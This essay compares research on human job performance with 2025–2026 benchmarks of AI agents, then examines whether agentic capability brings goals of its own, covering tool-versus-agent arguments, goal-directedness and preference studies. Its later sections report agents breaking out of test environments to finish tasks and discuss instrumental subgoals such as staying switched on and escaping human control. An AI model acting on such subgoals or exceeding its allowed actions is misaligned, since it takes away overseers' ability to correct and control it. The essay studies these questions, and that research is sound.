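Employees in studies of job performance all remember their previous days at work. Because they have this in common, the correlation between ability and performance doesn't measure how much the work depends on memory. AI agents differ widely in how much they remember. Suppose, as a simplification, that output equals ability times the share of past experience a worker retains. If every worker retains 90 percent, the most able produces the most. But an agent with an ability of 0.5 that retains 80 percent produces 0.40, while an agent with an ability of 1 that retains 30 percent produces 0.30.

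### Learning the job

In John Hunter's account, able people do better largely because they learn their jobs faster. Most AI agents can't learn in the same way, because companies usually keep a model's parameters fixed after release. An agent can keep what it learns at work only as text, either in the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, or in notes that the scaffold saves and shows to the model later.

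Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents gain from experience on six kinds of work. In one of them, an agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have obscure names. An agent that works out the naming early needs fewer searches for later questions, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge out of date. The researchers ran each system with and without its past experience and calculated

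gain = (score with experience − score without) / (best possible score − score without).

The best system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a gain from experience of 25.4 percent. For comparison, a system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 percent, because it gained 15 of the 60 points it was missing. Agents often held on to wrong beliefs they had formed early, even when feedback contradicted them. The models date from spring 2026, so newer ones may do better.

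*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Across the 11 models that played in the same scaffold, average score and improvement over the rounds correlate at about .87. Part of this correlation arises because improvement raises the average, but it suggests that more capable models also learn more from experience, as more able people do. However, Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, while Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores.

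Li and colleagues also changed the characters and layouts between rounds while keeping the rules the same. With these changes, Claude Opus 5's rate of improvement fell only from 4.1 to 3.5 points per round, but Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 4.9 to 2.2. The weaker learners sometimes repeated a choice that had worked before, such as the third menu item, after the menu had changed. This resembles the idea that general ability matters more in work that keeps changing.

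*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one professional role. A chip engineer, for example, reviews an old processor design, diagnoses a bug in it, adapts a fix and eventually writes a notice for customers. To pass an assignment, an agent has to satisfy every item on a checklist that averages 27 items, and failing an assignment ends the task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code scaffold, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks, with one retry allowed per assignment. Of the assignments it reached, it passed 86 percent of the first ones and between 66 and 85 percent of the later ones. The researchers didn't run the agents a second time without their memory, so the results don't show how much the agents learned from the work.

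### Memory beyond the context window

An agent that works for weeks has to start many new conversations, and it carries over only what its scaffold stores. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested this with 200 puzzles, eight from each of 25 types. In each type, a hidden rule turns one grid into another, and the type reappeared with new grids, often after a long gap. An agent received one penalty point for each worked example it requested and each wrong answer, and 16 for a failed puzzle. The researchers compared its penalties with those of the same agent when they wiped its memory before every puzzle.

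In a scaffold that lets an agent save notes, GLM-5.3 Flash spent 25 percent less on familiar puzzle types than it did without memory. A simple program that stored the worked examples and replayed them saved 44 percent. In one run the researchers examined, GLM had written down a rule for every type, but the scaffold showed it only six notes at a time and picked them before the puzzle appeared. GLM saw the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle type came up again. When the researchers told GLM to write a program for each type, check it and reuse it, the saving rose to 74 percent. Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model, saved only 3 percent with the same guidance, which could be due to chance.

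Notes didn't help either model with types of puzzle it hadn't seen before. Lenton and colleagues got a better result by training Qwen's parameters on GLM's moves. Qwen then solved between 47 and 52 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, compared with between 13 and 26 before the training, although part of the improvement came from learning to operate the scaffold.

It is also unclear how much an agent should condense its experience, because neither condensing it nor keeping the full history is always better. Asawa and colleagues measured a gain of 25.4 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see its full history and 18.2 percent when it kept its own notes. In one of Li and colleagues' games, where players combine ingredients to make gems, an agent responded to a single failed combination by writing itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. But the same method still gave Claude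 Opus 5 a higher average score than the full history did.

Poor memory weakens the analogy between human workers and current AI agents, but probably not permanently, because much of the problem lies in how people have designed the scaffolds. Until they fix it, a more capable model will have less chance to turn its ability into job knowledge. Training a model's parameters during use is closer to human learning, but the success with Qwen depended on having a stronger model to imitate.

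### Getting it right every time

Employers assume an accountant who can add up a column of figures will do so correctly nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they were consistently right across repeated tries and variants for 85.8 percent of the groups.

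These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got a version of it wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text and code would make fewer of these errors. The test also used single questions, with no tools or scaffold. An agent on a long task has to be right many times in a row, so even rare errors can compound.

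Models also differ far more in consistency than in the ability to succeed at least once. Kelly and colleagues compared 12 models and found that each could solve between 98.5 and 100 percent of question groups at least once in four tries, but the share each solved consistently ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026) reports a similar result for agents. On particle physics tasks, six of eight models had nearly the same score in their best runs (between .63 and .71 out of 1), and the differences in average scores came mostly from how often each model failed. This is like the difference between maximum and typical performance in people, except that researchers can measure both by running the same model again.

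*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two kinds of reliability from psychology. *Test-retest reliability* is how consistently a model answers when researchers repeat a question, and *parallel-forms reliability* is how consistently it answers when they change details that shouldn't matter. A benchmark score that is unstable in either way is a poor predictor of the model's behaviour, even on the same benchmark.

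Averaging over several runs fixes much of the measurement problem. If the reliability of one run is .50, the reliability of an average over eight runs is 8 × .50 / (1 + 7 × .50) = .89. But a customer who gives an agent one job gets one run, so even an accurate benchmark average can be a poor forecast of how that job will go. Inconsistency will matter less as models improve, since the best models are already much more consistent than the weakest, but it is unlikely to disappear. People make careless mistakes too.

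### Working style and effort

Conscientiousness predicts performance in people and is nearly unrelated to ability. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for a counterpart in records of agents' behavior. They collected 345,667 runs by 80 models in 50 scaffolds and analysed a sample of 27,803. From 318 features of the agents' actions and language, they kept the 79 that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. These formed six factors, which the researchers called planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

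Only planfulness correlated with greater success (.38). A planful model states its next step almost every time and plans again after checking a result. Newer models were more planful (a correlation of .42 with release date) and are also more capable, so planfulness may not add much to a forecast based on general capability. The success rates are also raw averages, which depend partly on which tasks each model attempted.

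Models that scored higher on the "Responsible" factor had less success (−.31). The factor measures cooperative language such as "we", "please" and "thanks", which was more common in older models, so the result doesn't show that careless agents do better. None of the six factors measures whether an agent admits a mistake or checks its work when no one will look.

Personality questionnaires are of little use for predicting how models behave. The average absolute correlation between models' answers to a standard questionnaire and the behavioural factors was only .11. For people, Zhao and colleagues cite a correlation of about .30 between self-reported traits and matching behaviour. An employer would have to judge an AI agent's working style from its past runs.

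Boredom and fatigue are less of a problem for agents than for people. In one of the games Li and colleagues studied, some people tested fewer ideas in later rounds, possibly because the work was tedious, while successful agents kept writing programs to check their predictions. Many companies let users set how long a model reasons before acting, but longer reasoning doesn't always improve results. In a pilot for the science benchmark, one model's results did not rise steadily as the reasoning setting increased.

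Models will probably continue to differ in style because companies train them differently. A company can also change its model's style in the next version, whereas an employer can rarely change an employee's personality.

### When to stop and when to ask

An experienced worker knows when a result is good enough and when to ask for help. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped looking for a better strategy once they had one that partly worked. After several failures in the gem game, Claude Opus 5 concluded that more valuable gems were impossible and kept to the ones it could already make.

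The researchers compared the agents with 21 to 30 college students per game. The three best students in each game changed their moves more between rounds than the agents did, and after a bad round they set a new personal best 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents. The best student in each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 had the higher average over all rounds (61.0 against 53.5), because exploring loses points. Comparing agents with only the best few students also makes people look better than they are on average.

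*Continual-ARC* indirectly measures how agents ask for help, because an agent can request a worked example, which counts as one wrong answer. With GPT-6 Luna, agents in three scaffolds requested 2.3 to 3.9 examples per puzzle, while a program that remembered earlier examples requested 1.4 to 2.6. The agents were often requesting information they had already received. This is mainly a failure of memory, and it doesn't show whether agents would ask a manager about an ambiguous instruction.

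Asking also helps only if an agent can use the answer. When agents in *Continual Learning Exam* were told what type of mistake they had made and given a second try, their completion rate rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These weaknesses look temporary, since companies could train AI models to explore more or ask better questions. But benchmarks that score only the finished answer give companies little reason to do so.

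### How much depends on the scaffold

People bring their own memory and attention to a job, but an AI model gets much of both from its scaffold. Li and colleagues ran each model in two scaffolds, the open-source OpenCode and the one made by the model's developer.

| Model | Scaffold | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.3 | 81.8 |
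| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 41.1 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 54.8 | 74.3 |

In OpenCode, Opus 5's average score is 12.7 points higher than Sol's. Moving Sol to Codex adds 13.7 points, enough to put it slightly ahead of Opus 5 in OpenCode. When both models use their developers' scaffolds, Opus 5 leads by 7.5 points. Li and colleagues think the developers' scaffolds work better because companies train their models in these scaffolds and design the scaffolds around the models' abilities.

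*Continual Learning Exam* shows a similar effect in professional work. Six models, each with one retry, completed an average of 28.2 percent of assignments in the Hermes-Agent scaffold and 16.8 percent in OpenClaw. This 11-point gap is about as large as the gap between the best and worst models within one scaffold (10 points in Hermes-Agent and 14 in OpenClaw). But more elaborate software isn't always better. Before its extra training, Qwen3.5-9B solved 31 of Lenton and colleagues' 100 unfamiliar puzzles in a plain loop and only 18 in a full scaffold with coding tools.

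Good equipment or a good manager can also raise a person's performance, but a model cannot act at all without software, so this difference from people will last. General capability will predict success best among agents that use equally good scaffolds. An employer who chooses a model by its benchmark scores but runs it in a poor scaffold may lose the whole advantage of the better model.

### Training on the test

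Training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark, or on the benchmark's own questions, is like coaching a person intensively for one exam. If coaching raised every applicant's score by the same amount, their order wouldn't change and neither would the test's validity, though everyone would look more able than they were. The damage comes from unequal coaching. If the gains from coaching are unrelated to ability and to performance, then

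validity after coaching = *r* / √(1 + *k*²),

where *r* is the validity without coaching and *k* is the spread of the gains divided by the spread of uncoached scores. With *r* at .50, the validity falls to .45 when *k* is .5 and to .35 when *k* is 1.

The same amount of uneven coaching lowers a correlation more when the test-takers are close in ability. Suppose that coaching adds variation to the scores equal to a tenth of the spread among models released over several years. The correlation of .92 between general capability and time horizon would hardly change. The ten best models have about a sixth of that spread, so for them *k* is about .6, and a correlation of .37 would fall to .32.

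Coaching does less harm to a test's predictive value when the test resembles the job. Practising for a hands-on welding test teaches someone to weld, whereas practising for a vocabulary test mostly improves their scores on vocabulary tests. Similarly, training on realistic software tasks may make a model a better software agent, and its score can remain a good guide to that kind of work, though a poorer one to other work.

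Dhar and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks become less useful as models learn tricks that work only on one test. Researchers can limit this problem by continually replacing the questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their exam and published only about a fifth of them, and Lenton and colleagues check new entries on 50 private rules. The problem will last as long as companies know what the tests are like and gain from high scores.

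### Conditions that favour machines

AI models start a job knowing far more than any new employee, and this advantage will last. To tell whether a model had learned something or already knew it, Asawa and colleagues disguised the names in their database, and Li and colleagues invented rules that contradict common sense. Most real jobs don't hide their rules this way, so an agent can do useful work on its first day in a field where a person would need years of training, and it depends less on learning the job.

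Agents can also share what they learn. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with fixed parameters stored lessons from feedback on their work, and other models benefited from those lessons. In *Continual-ARC*, one system learned from several users at once. Qwen saved 29 percent on unfamiliar puzzles after training on one user's puzzles and about 40 percent after training on two users' puzzles, but savings were no higher with four users. Lenton and colleagues note that one user's information could reach another, a risk they didn't measure.

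A company can run many copies of a model at once. If each copy has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five copies succeeds is 1 − .7⁵, or 83 percent. This is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer, so it helps more with fixing a failing program than with choosing a research direction. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the real chance.

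Copying also makes a correlation less useful to an employer. Suppose validity is .31 and an employer hires ten people who each score one standard deviation above average. Their expected performance is .31 standard deviations above average, and the individual errors in that forecast partly cancel out, so the group has about an 85 percent chance of doing better than average. If the employer instead ran ten copies of one AI model with the same score and validity, all ten would share the same error, and the chance would be only about 63 percent. An employer can make up for this by first trying out the model on the actual work, which is much easier than with a person. Running Claude Opus 5 through the whole *Continual Learning Exam*, with retries, cost about $720.

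## Does success at agentic tasks show that a system has goals of its own?

Testing an AI model on real work shows an employer how well it does assigned tasks. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems might cause serious harm, also want to know whether a system that does these tasks well will begin to pursue aims nobody assigned. Some think companies can build very general systems and keep them as *tools*, which answer questions or finish limited jobs while a person decides what happens next. Others think general capability brings agency with it, so a capable enough tool will end up acting on its own.

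The analogy with human intelligence seems to favour the second view, because intelligent people plainly are agents. But the idea that capability brings agency can mean any of three things:

1. A more capable model does better when someone gives it a goal.
2. People are more likely to use a more capable model as an agent.
3. A more capable model is more likely to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

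The studies of workers support the first claim. Supervisors' ratings and hands-on tests measure how well people do work that an employer assigned, and people with higher ability scores do it somewhat better. The link between index scores and time horizons supports the same claim for AI models, because METR sets every task.

Job studies offer little evidence about whether a system that succeeds at agentic tasks has goals of its own. Employers often give complex, loosely supervised jobs to people who seem capable, and companies may treat AI models the same way, but that is a prediction about what employers want.

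Job studies don't support the third claim. They didn't measure whether able workers have more aims of their own. Everyone in the samples had such aims, including the lowest scorers, so a correlation can't measure the influence of those aims, just as it can't for memory. The nearest finding is from Morgeson and colleagues, who found that more able workers defined their jobs more broadly, but employers still assigned those jobs. A high test score doesn't even imply a drive to do assigned work well, because ability and conscientiousness are almost unrelated in people.

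### Could general systems remain tools?

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects to picturing a very capable AI as a rational agent, an idea that researchers took from idealised models of human decision makers. Drexler instead proposes *comprehensive AI services*. According to *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, a service delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources and time. A translation service, for example, is finished when it returns the text, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal has no such stopping point. Enough services together could match the range of a general agent, and agents would be only one of the products available. Drexler's proposal implies that machines, unlike people, could have general ability without also having goals of their own.

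*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an EA Forum post written more than four years later, accepts much of this but identifies a large gap in Drexler's report, its neglect of *foundation models*, which companies train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Readers of the report could expect people to train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Today one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, so a single system can have general ability. This weakens the forecast of many specialised systems more than it weakens the distinction between bounded and open-ended work, because a general model that answers one question and stops is still providing a service.

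The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs, which only compute and leave people to approve and carry out every action, will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act and learn from the results. Branwen's reason is that every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem. Even answering a question involves choices, such as what to look up or calculate next, and a system can learn to make those choices better.

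*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Suppose someone asks a planning tool for the best plan that uses only the resources at hand. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. Despite the title, the argument doesn't require the tool to want anything, and the person can still reject the plan.

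One reply to Branwen is that models get most of their ability by learning to predict fixed collections of text, so the agentic part could be a thin layer that people add for some uses and leave out for others. Plenty of software, such as the spreadsheet, also stays passive because its users like it that way. Still, companies now use reinforcement learning heavily and sell agents widely, which supports Branwen's second claim, about what people build and buy.

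*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whether or not their developers want that. This is closer to the third claim, and it needs evidence about the models themselves.

### A capable system designed without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) agree that companies are heading toward powerful agents and propose building something else. They divide agency into intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and *goal-directedness* (preferring some outcomes to others). A fully paralysed person may be very intelligent but has no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. They argue that a system needs all three to escape human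 control, so removing one should prevent most such dangers.

Bengio and colleagues' design, called Scientist AI, is meant to have no goals to pursue and very few ways to affect the world. One component, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data, weighted by how well they fit and how simple they are. The other takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaging over the theories. Given the theories, each answer has only one correct probability, so the system has no room to choose a probability for its effect on the world. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the estimates closer to the correct value. So far, researchers have used the methods behind the design only for narrow subjects and with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models.

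Bengio and colleagues describe the main weakness of the plan. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers with ordinary software and feed back the results. That loop would be an agent with a goal supplied by the user, even though the model inside it had no goals. The design could therefore succeed against the third claim and still fail against the second. They propose that the Scientist AI also estimate each answer's probability of harm and withhold any answer for which it exceeds a set threshold. They want laws as well, since they don't think technical measures are enough.

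The same paper gives an argument leading from the first claim to the third. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, help with almost any goal, so a system that is very good at pursuing an assigned goal might adopt them without being asked. AI agents have sometimes broken out of test environments to finish a task, so an assigned goal can lead to steps that nobody authorised. The studies of job performance don't show how common this will be, because employees are constrained by laws, social pressure and the wish to keep their jobs.

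### Effort toward a given goal

Task success mixes ability with effort, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the capabilities it has toward a given goal, and calculate

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

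The tasks involved arranging virtual blocks into towers, and in two of the four main tasks the model had to estimate the blocks' heights from imprecise measurements. In one of those two, it had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. Suppose two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower, the model's measuring skill should allow 17 cm, and it builds one of 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm over random choice when its skill should allow a gain of 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or .75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its skill allows.

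Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately, then gave it the whole task. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built poor towers.

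The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, but their goal-directedness was not strongly related to their abilities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified set of towers, yet did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, which still remained far below what its abilities allowed.

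Eight models from spring 2025 are too few to rule out a relation with capability, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. Combining several steps is also a skill in itself, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than a lack of goal-directed behaviour. Every goal came from the prompt, so the results concern how hard a model works toward goals that others give it.

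### Preferences that nobody assigned

If a model has goals of its own, it should at least have stable preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. They looked for *cycles*, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fewer cycles and firmer preferences.

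Those models only had to name an option, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models start work on whatever they picked. When the models chose between two questions to answer, the more capable ones again had fewer cycles (a correlation of −.67 with a general capability index) and stronger preferences (.51). Weak models often favoured an option because of its position, which creates cycles when the order is random. Without the six models most biased by position, the correlation with cycles was −.60. For professional tasks, a similar exclusion left only −.25, which could easily be chance.

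Some of the preferences are hard to trace to training. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, and this gap grew with capability. When Wang and colleagues gave the models "free time" with a web browser and other tools, more capable models took more actions (a correlation of .65). Some drew fractals, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

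This is the best evidence for the third claim, but it supports only a weak version. Nobody asked the models to dislike tedium, and more capable models disliked it more. But picking one of two tasks on request, or filling ten turns of free time, requires much less than forming an aim and working toward it over days. The models also ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, so the correlations would probably be weaker among the leading models alone, as with other measures of capability.

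In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck had models play for points in a game where the highest score carried a penalty, such as being shut down. They varied the size of the penalty to see whether the models traded it off against points consistently. Of 48 combinations of model and penalty type, only four showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable preference.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first ranked each of seven models' preferences, and the rankings predicted 94 percent of further choices. Then they entered the models in writing contests and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. In each pair of entries, one was written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome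 in the bottom third. A panel of AI judges compared 8,400 such pairs without seeing the outcomes.

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first entry |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models' preferences made no reliable difference to their writing, while a plain request for effort made a large one. The models may have treated the sponsor as fiction, but they wrote worse for harmful causes, so they didn't ignore what the money was for. People usually put more effort into things they want, but for these models, on short writing tasks, a ranking of outcomes seems to have been just a pattern in their answers. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test whether that changes as models become more capable.

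### Do failures point in one direction?

If a system pursued a goal of its own, its departures from instructions should tend the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore gave models the same question at least 30 times and split their errors in two:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's error can be divided into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. Hägele and colleagues call the share due to variance *error-incoherence*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose the longer the models reasoned or acted. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger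 Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. The LessWrong user RobertM disputes this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, partly because error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise while total error falls. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of .30 and a variance of .10, and a strong one has .02 and .06. The strong model has less of both, but its error-incoherence is 75 percent, compared with 25 percent for the weak model. RobertM also points out that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. A reply from the paper's side agreed that some of the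 writing overstated the implications for safety, and suggested a narrower name for what the experiments measured, "cross-sample error-consistency".

Bias isn't proof of a goal either, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer may not know the right one. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an earlier essay that inspired the experiments, argued that a system good enough at achieving outcomes is dangerous whether or not it behaves coherently, as people are to other animals.

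Hägele and colleagues also describe a case in which consistent errors would outweigh random ones. If developers train a model toward a badly chosen objective, greater capability reduces its random errors and its failures to learn that objective, leaving the gap between the objective and what the developers meant. Such a model would reliably pursue an unwanted goal that came from the people who trained it.
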